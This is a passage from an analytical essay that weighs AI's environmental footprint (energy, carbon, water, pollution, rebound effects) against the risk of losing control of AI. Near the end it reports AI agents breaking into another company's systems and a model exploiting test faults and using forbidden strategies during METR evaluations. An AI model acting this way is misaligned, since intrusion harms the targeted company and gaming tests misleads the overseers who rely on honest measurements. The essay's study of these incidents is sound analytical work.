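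The statement doesn't mention loss of control, but one of its signatories, the Existential Risk Observatory, is an organisation mainly concerned with human extinction. At least one group therefore cares about both threats.

When the planet is near a limit, each additional tonne of carbon dioxide is more dangerous, whatever its source. A tonne from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a cement works, and AI is responsible for a small share of the total. Singling out AI therefore requires a further reason.

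Growth is one possible reason, since data centres are expanding much faster than most industries. Another, from The New Republic, is that AI's damage is unnecessary. People need farms, and giving up fossil fuels is complicated because so much of daily life depends on them, but AI "provides nothing that we truly need". AI also uses minerals, such as lithium, that the switch to clean energy requires. In January 2026, Hansson similarly argued that the world should spend its limited resources on vital things and that using AI is usually like cracking a nut with a hammer.

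Few people who use AI for medical research or translation would agree that it is useless. Even Hansson grants that it has some practical benefits, and he wants universities to build their own tools that they can control better. If AI were useless, people would lose nothing by giving it up, and even modest environmental damage would justify stopping it.

The New Republic essay also calls for shutting AI down. That would end the risk of losing control of it too, so anyone who accepts this remedy need not rank the two threats. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt superintelligence for different reasons. Hansson, who shares both concerns, compares developing human-level AI to a zebra creating a lion that copies itself and grows stronger with each generation.

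### The 2021 argument about who pays

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, programs that learn to predict text, were becoming too big. They wrote that at the scale developers had reached, "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

"First" here meant first among the costs that researchers should weigh before building a larger model. Other costs included biased training data and text that misleads readers into thinking the model understands what it writes. The comparison was between larger and smaller models and did not cover extinction.

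Much of Bender and colleagues' argument was about fairness. Climate change hits the most marginalised people first, who were also the least likely to benefit from language models. The researchers asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models in Dhivehi, their language. They also pointed out that a data centre running on renewable energy may be taking it from somebody else.

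Bender and colleagues count a harm as worse when it falls on people who get nothing in return, whereas adding up deaths or dollars treats it the same whoever suffers it. Their view gives a strong reason to object to AI's environmental footprint even if the total harm is modest. It doesn't settle which threat is greater, though, because people in the Maldives haven't agreed to the risk of losing control of AI either, and they have almost no say over the companies that might cause it.

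In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products are part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, and that they distract from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The claim that these warnings distract from other harms needs evidence about how people divide their attention.

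### Systemic environmental risk

A stronger version of the argument concerns systemic environmental risk, which comes from what people do with AI rather than from what AI consumes. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment by the German Informatics Society, warn that such harm can spread from one sector to another and may be irreversible.

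*Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a conference paper that argues for designing AI around the needs of the whole planet, illustrates what "systemic" means with an example that doesn't involve AI. Warmer seas change which animals eat which, and jellyfish multiply. They clog the cooling intakes of coastal power plants, which then shut down. An engineer who examined only the power plant or only the fish would have missed the danger.

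Schön and colleagues sort the causes and effects into three levels. The first is the structural conditions under which companies develop AI: a few firms hold most of the power, regulation is weak, markets reward growth, and outsiders can't see how the systems work. The second is the mechanisms that amplify environmental harm under those conditions, such as the rebound effect and path dependence, in which current investments make later alternatives more expensive. The third is the impacts themselves, such as depleted resources, lost local knowledge, and ecosystems that recover less easily from shocks. These impacts can feed back into the structural conditions. For example, if AI replaces farmers' knowledge of local crops, the farmers come to depend more on the company that sells the AI.

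The oil and gas industry shows how the levels connect. Technology companies sell AI to oil producers because the business is lucrative. A climate-policy expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed said that Microsoft has a relatively large number of these contracts. The expert also said that tech companies' promises of climate neutrality leave out their services to oil and gas, and that outsiders must rely mostly on promotional videos to work out what the software does.

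AI can make oil easier to find by using data from past exploration to predict where to drill and how an underground reservoir will behave. The other interviewee, a petroleum engineer, said India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells were productive. Better predictions mean fewer dry wells and a lower cost per barrel, so companies can profitably pump more oil and sell it for less, which gives customers less reason to switch to alternatives. The policy expert's main concern was that AI will keep fossil-fuel companies competitive for longer, much as fracking did by opening up reserves they couldn't previously reach.

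AI helps companies extract more fuel, which adds to carbon emissions. New wells can also destroy forests, leak and force communities to move. Some of the extra fuel then powers AI itself, because data centres with their own gas plants become major customers for it.

Each step in this chain is ordinary economics and the whole is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Three good wells don't show how many the company's geologists would have found without AI, and oil output also depends on prices and government policy. Schön and colleagues interviewed only two people for each case study and describe the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence. Both of the oil and gas experts they interviewed acknowledged that AI also helps to detect leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, a benefit that weighs against this argument.

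Self-driving cars offer a case with numbers. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which automation cut a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, through better fuel economy. But people who can work or sleep on the road may travel further, and empty cars drive around between passengers. If emissions per mile fall by 21%, the saving disappears once mileage grows by a factor $1+g$ such that

$$0.79 \times (1 + g) = 1, \qquad g \approx 0.27.$$

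A 27% increase in driving would cancel the climate benefit of self-driving cars. Estimates of the increase range from 2% to 47%, so these cars could either help or harm the climate. With manufacturing and infrastructure included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric cars. A test of a single car would not capture the increase in driving that could offset the benefit.

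The systemic version poses a problem for the five-step argument. AI's direct footprint is measurable but small compared with that of the whole economy. Systemic damage could be far larger, but nobody has measured it, and Schön and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify or to trace to AI. Combining the certainty of the footprint with the scale of the systemic risks doesn't identify any one harm that is both certain and large. Systemic environmental risk is a serious possibility whose probability is unknown, and people describe loss of control in the same way.

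### Whether ecological collapse could be existential

The New Republic essay's phrase "existential threat" is a much larger claim than its evidence supports. Water shortages and toxic waste can ruin lives, but they aren't existential threats by themselves. To justify the phrase, the essay would have to show that ecological collapse could be existential and that AI would cause a significant part of it.

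EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity, denies that ecological collapse could be an existential threat. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it considers three ways ecological breakdown might kill everyone: essential natural systems fail, one ecosystem's collapse sets off others, or people run out of something they need.

The essay estimates that keeping essential systems from failing would take roughly 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of those now alive. It bases this on each basic service that nature provides needing between 1 and 20 species, multiplied by the number of distinct types of habitat, between 85 and 500. At projected extinction rates, the essay argues, losing the other 99% would take thousands of years.

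This calculation is very rough, as the essay says. The list of services is incomplete, and the species that provide them depend on other species that the estimate leaves out. Elsewhere the essay suggests more cautiously that people could survive the loss of half of all species, and perhaps as many as 90%. The calculation also covers only what a small number of people would need to stay alive. An ecological collapse that left a few survivors would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered.

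EcoResilience Initiative examines whether ecological collapse cascades by looking at places where people or volcanoes destroyed an entire ecosystem, such as the forests that American forces sprayed with Agent Orange in Vietnam. Neighbouring ecosystems didn't collapse, and the devastated areas tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. But recovery is easier when healthy land nearby can supply seeds and animals, and damage to the whole planet would leave no such land. EcoResilience Initiative itself observes that cascades seem more common when climate change alters the physical conditions on which ecosystems depend.

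The argument about resources is the most convincing. The atmosphere holds enough oxygen to last for hundreds of thousands of years even if all oxygen production stopped, and phosphorus for fertiliser should last about a thousand years. People can desalinate water and replace scarce minerals at a higher cost. The argument is weakest on soil, because the essay offers as reassurance that half of the world's soil will last 1,000 years or more, which means the other half will run out sooner.

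In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change and should study whether it could lead to the collapse of societies worldwide, or even to extinction. They are mostly concerned with indirect routes, in which famine, extreme weather, war and disease could strike together and make each other worse. A world weakened in this way might fail to recover from some other disaster. They don't claim that extinction is likely.

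EcoResilience Initiative and Kemp and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. EcoResilience Initiative accepts that ecological collapse could finally destroy a civilisation already badly weakened by war or an engineered disease, but it considers this contribution small. Kemp and colleagues think nobody has studied the contribution well enough to know. The evidence suggests that ecological failure is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe, and the indirect contribution to existential risk is still uncertain.

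The case for taking a poorly understood worst outcome of climate change seriously closely resembles the case for studying loss of control. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about climate change can't consistently reject it about AI merely because loss of control is speculative.

### Tipping points and AI's share

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps going by itself. In the Amazon, deforestation and higher temperatures dry out the forest, fires follow, and savanna replaces the trees. Past a certain point, this could continue even if people stopped cutting down trees. Tipping points seem to answer the objection that AI's share of the damage is small, because a small amount of additional damage near a threshold could have an enormous effect.

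The trouble is that nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. Let $f(T)$ be the probability per degree that a threshold lies just above the present temperature $T$. If AI adds a small amount of warming $\Delta T$, it raises the chance of crossing the threshold by about

$$\Delta P \approx f(T)\,\Delta T.$$

Suppose that a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next two degrees of warming. Then $f(T)$ is 0.5 per degree, and an extra hundredth of a degree raises the chance of crossing the threshold by half a percentage point. The numbers are invented, but they show that the added risk is proportional to the added warming. Tipping points therefore make AI's emissions more dangerous only to the same extent as those from any other source of the same size.

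Half a percentage point isn't negligible if the result is a catastrophe, and a defender of the ecological argument can reasonably say that it is comparable to the probabilities some people give for losing control of AI. But the consequences have to be comparable too, and losing a rainforest, though terrible, would be far less severe than losing humanity. EcoResilience Initiative goes further, claiming that none of the known climate tipping points appears to threaten civilisation's survival. Kemp and colleagues dispute that sort of confidence.

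For someone who measures severity by harm to other species, ecological damage can be among the worst outcomes even if it never endangers humanity. However, this is a reason to work on environmental damage in general, and the seriousness of AI's ecological threat still depends on how much damage AI adds.

### The claim that AI will solve climate change

Technology companies and international bodies often present AI as a way to fight climate change. If AI prevents more environmental damage than it causes, slowing its expansion would harm the environment, which reverses the fourth step. The most ambitious version of this claim is that sufficiently advanced AI will invent whatever the world needs to stop warming, so today's emissions are justified.

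Hansson replies that the world doesn't need inventions, because people have known the solutions for decades, such as phasing out fossil fuels and reversing deforestation. He argues that governments and companies haven't carried them out because they pursue short-term profit, a problem AI makes worse. The groups behind the Green Screen Coalition's statement object more conditionally, arguing that AI can't be a climate solution as long as it runs on fossil fuels and helps companies extract them.

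Hansson's reply is too strong. A known solution may still be expensive, and cheaper technology can weaken the opposition he blames. Solar power spread much faster once it cost less than coal in many places. If AI helped engineers design better batteries, it would make a known solution easier to adopt.

Pérez-Ortiz is right that invention is only part of the problem. He separates "tame" problems, which have a clear goal and a measurable answer, from "wicked" ones, in which people disagree about the goal and every intervention changes the situation. Turning a wind farm's turbines to catch the most wind is a tame problem, and AI is good at it. Deciding who gives up oil revenue, and how quickly, is a wicked one. An AI system might propose an excellent plan, but governments could ignore it as they have ignored others.

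Schön and colleagues warn against "digital solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social and environmental problems without any change in consumption, economic structures or political power. This belief can do harm before anyone builds the promised technology, because it gives people a reason to put off cheaper measures that already work and to excuse today's emissions. Carbon dioxide emitted now stays in the atmosphere whether or not the technology is ever built.

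The promise that AI will help with climate change also covers two very different kinds of AI. A small program that adjusts wind turbines uses little energy and has no prospect of escaping human control, but its usefulness doesn't justify building vast data centres for general-purpose systems. An AI that could invent a solution to climate change and persuade governments to adopt it would have to be exceptionally good at science, planning and politics. Carlsmith worries about losing control of AI because of those same abilities, so anyone who dismisses the ecological threat by relying on such a system has more reason to worry about loss of control.

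## Measurements and projections of AI's environmental footprint

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can measure AI's environmental footprint directly, even though much of the ecological argument's strength comes from being about measurable harm. Utilities meter whole data centres rather than the AI inside them, and most AI companies don't publish how much electricity their models use. Researchers therefore estimate almost every global figure by working out how many machines exist, assuming how hard they run, and multiplying the resulting electricity use by an average amount of carbon, water or land per kilowatt-hour.

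### Electricity used by all data centres

Most studies start from the IEA's figures. The agency estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh, a rise of 17%, and in April 2026 it projected 950 TWh for 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the 2030 projection to about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

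The IEA forecasts that global electricity use will also rise, from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share of global use would grow from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for a little under a tenth of the increase. China's economy alone would add five times as much as data centres. In rich countries, however, data centres cause more than 20% of the growth in demand, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*.

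Because the industry is secretive, the IEA bases its estimates on shipments of AI servers and uses satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large AI data centres, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, an account of the November report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Those sites had a capacity of about 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times more than two years earlier.

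Data centres' electricity use depends on how heavily their machines are used as well as how many there are. The world's data centres now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, but the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 is equivalent to an average of only 55 gigawatts. If actual utilisation were five percentage points higher than the IEA assumes, the yearly total would rise by about 50 TWh. In the United Nations University report, Aczel and colleagues estimate 448 TWh for 2025, about 8% less than the IEA. The gap gives some idea of how uncertain estimates are even for a past year.

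The projections could also prove too high or too low. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland plan far more capacity than local grids can support, and shortages of memory chips and power equipment are slowing construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Investors could also lose enthusiasm. But the IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection if the bottlenecks ease and energy-intensive uses of AI catch on. In the fastest-growth scenario it published in 2025, data centres would use about 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035.

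### AI's share

None of these totals is a figure for AI. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides, gives growth of 40% for conventional ones. Those two rates and the two totals are enough to work out the split. If $A$ is the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, in TWh, then

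$$3A + 1.4\,(485 - A) = 950, \qquad A \approx 170.$$

On these figures, AI-focused data centres used about 35% of the total in 2025 and will use a little over half in 2030. The answer is sensitive to rounding. If "triple" means 2.8 times, $A$ is about 195, and if it means 3.2 times, about 150.

Aczel and colleagues use much lower shares, 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2030, which come to about 90 and 378 TWh. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since an AI-focused data centre can do other work and an ordinary one can run AI. AI probably used between 90 and 170 TWh in 2025, or 0.3 to 0.6% of the world's electricity.

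Publicity often fails to distinguish AI's footprint from that of all data centres. The UN's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), has a subtitle about "AI's water use" and "its power use" in 2030, but the figures that follow are for all data centres. Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* likewise describes all of the 945 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for 2030 as AI-related, although the same page quotes an expert's objection that it is "not scientifically accurate to place the whole burden" on AI. Treating the data-centre totals as AI's footprint overstates it by a factor of about two for 2030 and three to five for 2025.

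Nobody outside the companies can say in detail where AI's electricity goes. Aczel and colleagues estimate that everyday use accounts for 80 to 90% of it, and training for most of the rest. They also estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 watt-hours each:

$$2.5 \times 10^9 \times 0.42\ \text{Wh} \times 365 \approx 383\ \text{GWh a year}.$$

That is 0.38 TWh, or less than 0.5% of even the lower estimate for AI. Other products and heavier tasks must use nearly all the rest, unless one of the estimates is badly wrong. A long, high-resolution video clip can use more than 415 watt-hours, about a thousand times as much as a text prompt, but companies don't publish how many clips they generate.

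The figures for training are also uncertain. Aczel and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Their figure of 100 gigawatt-hours for GPT-5 is extrapolated from its predecessors. The LSE Grantham Institute's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment?* (2025) points out that researchers can measure the energy use of open models by running them on their own machines, but most people use commercial models, whose developers do not disclose this information.

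### Carbon

Aczel and colleagues estimate data centres' emissions by multiplying their electricity use by the average emissions from generating a kilowatt-hour. They get 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2025 and project 399 million for 2030. (Carbon dioxide equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Both totals work out to 0.42 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the projection assumes that the world's electricity gets no cleaner.

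The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030. In the agency's November projections, data centres' electricity use doubles by 2030 while their emissions rise by 70%. In April it had projected that their emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million now. A 70% rise would bring them to about 300 million tonnes in 2030, a quarter less than Aczel and colleagues' figure.

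A world average can be misleading for a particular data centre. Kitson reports that by 2030 the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal nearly half for China's AI data centres, while renewables supply about 70% in the European Union. Averages also don't show the effect of rising demand. If a new data centre keeps an old power station open, its effect is the pollution from that station, which can be far above average. Aczel and colleagues mention a coal plant in Clover, Virginia, whose owners have postponed its closure to 2045 as data centres push up demand.

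Alex de Vries-Gao tried to isolate AI's footprint in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, a peer-reviewed 2025 article in the journal *Patterns*. He combined estimates of the power that AI hardware draws with the company-wide emissions and water use that data-centre operators disclose. He estimated AI's 2025 emissions at between 33 and 80 million tonnes, a wide range largely because the operators don't separate AI from their other business. Aczel and colleagues' 20% share gives 38 million tonnes, and a 35% share of the IEA's total gives about 60 million. All of these estimates are between 0.1 and 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

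### Water, land and electronic waste

Aczel and colleagues estimate the water footprint of data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 and 9.3 trillion in 2030. They multiplied the electricity by about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, an average for generating it, so the figures don't include water used to cool the data centres themselves. Power stations use water for cooling, and hydroelectric systems have especially large water footprints. In Brazil, which relies on hydropower, a kilowatt-hour has nearly three times the average water footprint, although its carbon footprint is 77% below average.

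The 2030 total of 9.3 trillion litres equals the basic domestic needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 20 litres each per day, a bare minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. It is about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water that people withdraw worldwide each year, mostly for farming. The comparison is loose because some of the footprint is evaporation rather than withdrawal.

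Global percentages don't show the strain a data centre can put on local water supplies during a drought. Microsoft's site in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, consumed about 84 million litres in the dry year of 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Google has a permit for 5.5 billion litres a year at its site in Mesa, Arizona. UNRIC also lists Uruguay, where plans for a water-intensive data centre coincided with a 2023 drought that left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The drought helps explain why people objected to the plans, but the data centre hadn't been built and so couldn't have caused the shortage.

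The land footprint also comes mainly from supplying electricity. It is projected to grow from 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 to more than 14,500 in 2030, which would be about 0.01 percent of the Earth's land. Power infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction take up far more of this area than the data centre buildings.

Reducing one footprint can increase another. According to Aczel and colleagues' averages, replacing coal with bioenergy (burning crops or wood) cuts the carbon footprint by 72% but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. A company could accurately report falling emissions while doing more damage to rivers and forests.

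AI infrastructure is projected to produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, depending on how soon companies replace their servers and whether anyone reuses the parts. People discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, so even the upper figure would be a small addition to the global total. The harm depends more on where the waste ends up than on its tonnage, because badly run dumps expose the people who work and live there to toxic substances.

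### Air pollution and the turbines in Memphis

Power stations also emit fine particles and gases that damage people's lungs and hearts. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 preprint by Han, Wu and colleagues, calculates the pollution from power stations, backup generators and chip factories, then uses a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how it would spread and how many people it would make ill or kill. It projects that, if demand grows quickly, American data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths in 2030 and health costs of more than $20 billion a year.

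These numbers also cover all data centres. They depend on how clean power stations are by 2030, and most of the dollar total reflects the value economists assign to avoiding a death. Still, 1,300 deaths a year in one country is a serious harm that carbon accounting leaves out.

The best-known local case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a former appliance factory in 2024. xAI wanted more power than the grid could quickly provide, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air permit. The company and local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, disputed this. It photographed 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025, and its thermal images suggested most were running.

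The turbines emitted an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which made the site one of the area's largest sources, according to the LSE Grantham Institute. The estimate depends on the number and type of turbines and how much they ran, so it is less certain than exhaust measurements would be. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The nearest neighbourhood, Boxtown, is a historically Black community that already lived beside heavy industry, including a gas-fired power station and an oil refinery. The city tested the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels, but critics pointed out that it hadn't measured ozone, a main ingredient of smog.

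In July 2025 the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their pollution. The company had already been running turbines at the site for about a year, while lawyers argued over whether they counted as temporary. Residents breathed the exhaust during that time, though the people using xAI's chatbot could be anywhere in the world.

Memphis may be unusual in lacking a permit, but on-site gas power is spreading. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of it by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is dozens of times the capacity in Memphis. Operators have to install 30 to 70% more generating equipment than they need on average so that the power never fails. Good pollution controls could greatly reduce the damage at each site, though that damage is illness and death in particular places rather than a global catastrophe.

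### How much the emissions warm the planet

Warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so it is possible to estimate the effect of one year's emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives a best estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A billion tonnes is a gigatonne (Gt). Take the IEA's April projection for 2030 and assume 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour:

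$$950 \times 10^9\ \text{kWh} \times 0.4\ \text{kg/kWh} = 3.8 \times 10^{11}\ \text{kg} = 0.38\ \text{Gt}$$

$$0.38\ \text{Gt} \times \frac{0.45\ ^\circ\text{C}}{1{,}000\ \text{Gt}} \approx 0.00017\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Fossil fuels emit about 38 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, of which data centres would account for about 1%. Each year of data centre emissions at that level would warm the planet by less than 0.0002 °C on a central estimate. The IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C of warming per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide gives between 0.00010 and 0.00024 °C.

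The assumption of 0.4 kg is reasonable but slightly pessimistic. It is close to Aczel and colleagues' 0.42 kg, but the IEA's numbers imply about 0.3 kg in 2030. The table shows how the result changes with a cleaner grid, faster growth (1,700 TWh, roughly the IEA's highest case for 2035) or a dirtier grid (0.9 kg, which is typical of coal).

| Case | Electricity (TWh) | CO₂ per kWh (kg) | Emissions a year (Gt) | Share of fossil CO₂ | Warming per year of emissions (°C) |
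|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner grid | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 0.00014 |
| Worked example | 950 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.0% | 0.00017 |
| Faster growth | 1,700 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.8% | 0.00031 |
| Dirtier grid | 950 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.3% | 0.00038 |
| Faster growth and dirtier grid | 1,700 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 4.0% | 0.00069 |

Even when multiplied by four, as in the last row, the result is below a thousandth of a degree. But emissions accumulate. If they started at 0.38 Gt in 2030 and doubled every five years until 2050, they would total about 41 Gt, enough to warm the planet by 0.02 °C. Data centres would then be using about 15,000 TWh a year, more than half of the world's current electricity use. That growth assumption is extreme, and AI would account for only part of the emissions.

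A small temperature change can still kill many people, because it affects everybody. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, *Nature Communications*, 2021) estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death from heat by 2100. At that rate, each year of data centre emissions at 0.38 Gt would cause about 86,000 deaths over the century. In the paper's main scenario the planet warms by about 4 °C, which is more than most current forecasts, so the true figure is probably lower. But the estimate also leaves out deaths from floods, hunger and war. Someone who measures severity in deaths should therefore take data centres' emissions seriously, even though the warming they cause is too small for any thermometer to detect.

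A tonne of emissions might matter more near a tipping point. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next two degrees of warming, as assumed earlier, data centres' emissions in 2030 would raise the chance of crossing it by less than one in ten thousand.

### Emissions that AI could save

AI may also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as making factories and power grids more efficient, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers use. That is around 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity all data centres are projected to use in 2030. In 2025 the agency concluded that widespread adoption of these uses could offset the emissions from data centres.

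Nicholas Stern and colleagues made a larger estimate in *Green and intelligent*, published in *npj Climate Action* in 2025. They examined how far AI could speed up the switch to cleaner products in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. By 2035, AI might cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year, compared with an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 Gt from data centres.

The savings in both studies depend on people adopting the technology, whereas the data centres are already under construction. AI might improve the taste of plant-based meat, but shoppers would still have to buy it. The IEA found that energy companies lack the digital skills to use AI well, and that open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Stern and colleagues argue that governments would have to steer AI towards these uses.

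The main objection is the rebound effect, in which people would buy more of whatever AI made cheaper to produce. The IEA expects AI to lower energy costs in heavy industry by 3 to 10 percentage points, which is enough to matter to a steel mill with thin profits. Nobody has a reliable global figure for the rebound, but a rebound of 50% would cancel the entire net benefit if we use Stern and colleagues' lowest estimate of savings (3.2 Gt) and their highest estimate of data centres' emissions (1.6 Gt). With their most favourable figures, the rebound would have to exceed 90%.

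The same effect applies to AI's own energy use. Let $e$ be the energy per task, and suppose the price of a task falls in step with it. If the number of tasks responds to price with elasticity $\varepsilon$ (the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price, for small changes), total energy use varies as

$$E \propto e^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the energy used per task falls by 90%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, total energy use falls by about two-thirds. If it is 1, total use stays the same, and if it is 1.2, total use rises by nearly 60%. Greater efficiency therefore increases total energy use only if the elasticity is above 1. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed it with coal in nineteenth-century England.

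AI's recent history looks like a case of efficiency gains increasing total energy use. Energy per task keeps falling steeply, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Kaveh Madani, who led the United Nations University study, concludes that cheaper AI leads to so much extra use that it outweighs the efficiency savings, as UNRIC reports. He may be right about the total, but the figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth. AI systems also gained new abilities, such as writing large programs, that people would have wanted even without the efficiency gains. Separating the two causes would require usage data that companies keep private.

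### Effects outside the calculation

On any of these estimates, data centres' direct emissions are far too small to cause a global catastrophe, although their environmental burden is growing. To warm the planet by a tenth of a degree between 2025 and 2050, they would have to emit about 9 Gt of CO2 a year, nearly a quarter of all fossil emissions today. Even then, they would be one of many causes of any catastrophe.

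AI-driven economic growth may raise emissions more than data centres do. The IEA thinks this growth could increase energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. If emissions rose in proportion, they would increase by roughly 0.4 to 1.5 Gt a year, which equals or exceeds the emissions from data centres in most of the cases above. The increase might be smaller, because much of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, which need less energy for each additional dollar. The IEA expects energy policy to matter far more than AI-driven growth.

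Gas plants pose a different problem because they last for decades. According to TRT Haber, by August 2026 developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas fleet. They won't build all of it. But if AI companies fail or their chips become more efficient, the owners of the finished plants will look for other customers, and the emissions will continue but be attributed to other uses.

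If AI causes an ecological catastrophe, it will probably be through systemic environmental risks, such as cheaper oil or an economy that consumes much more of everything. Multiplying a data centre's electricity use by an average footprint can't measure these effects.

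## Tests and incidents that bear on loss of control

The direct evidence on loss of control comes from tests, in which researchers give AI systems tasks under controlled conditions, and from incidents, in which a system does something nobody asked for. Before 2026, most of the evidence came from tests. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators were able to read what the agents wrote to one another during the break-in.

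### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

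$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability of success is one half, so a model with a one-day horizon fails at about half of day-long tasks.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal takes both figures from The Information. This rate amounts to tenfold growth in a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). If it continued,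 in about 20 months models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a year.

The trend METR has measured in the length of tasks AI can complete may not continue, and the tasks aren't typical of all work. Most have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models very effectively on such tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't find any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

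These weaknesses are less reassuring about loss of control than about research. A model with poor judgement about which research to pursue could still be very good at hacking, where success can be checked because a break-in either works or doesn't.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

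### Self-replication and test awareness

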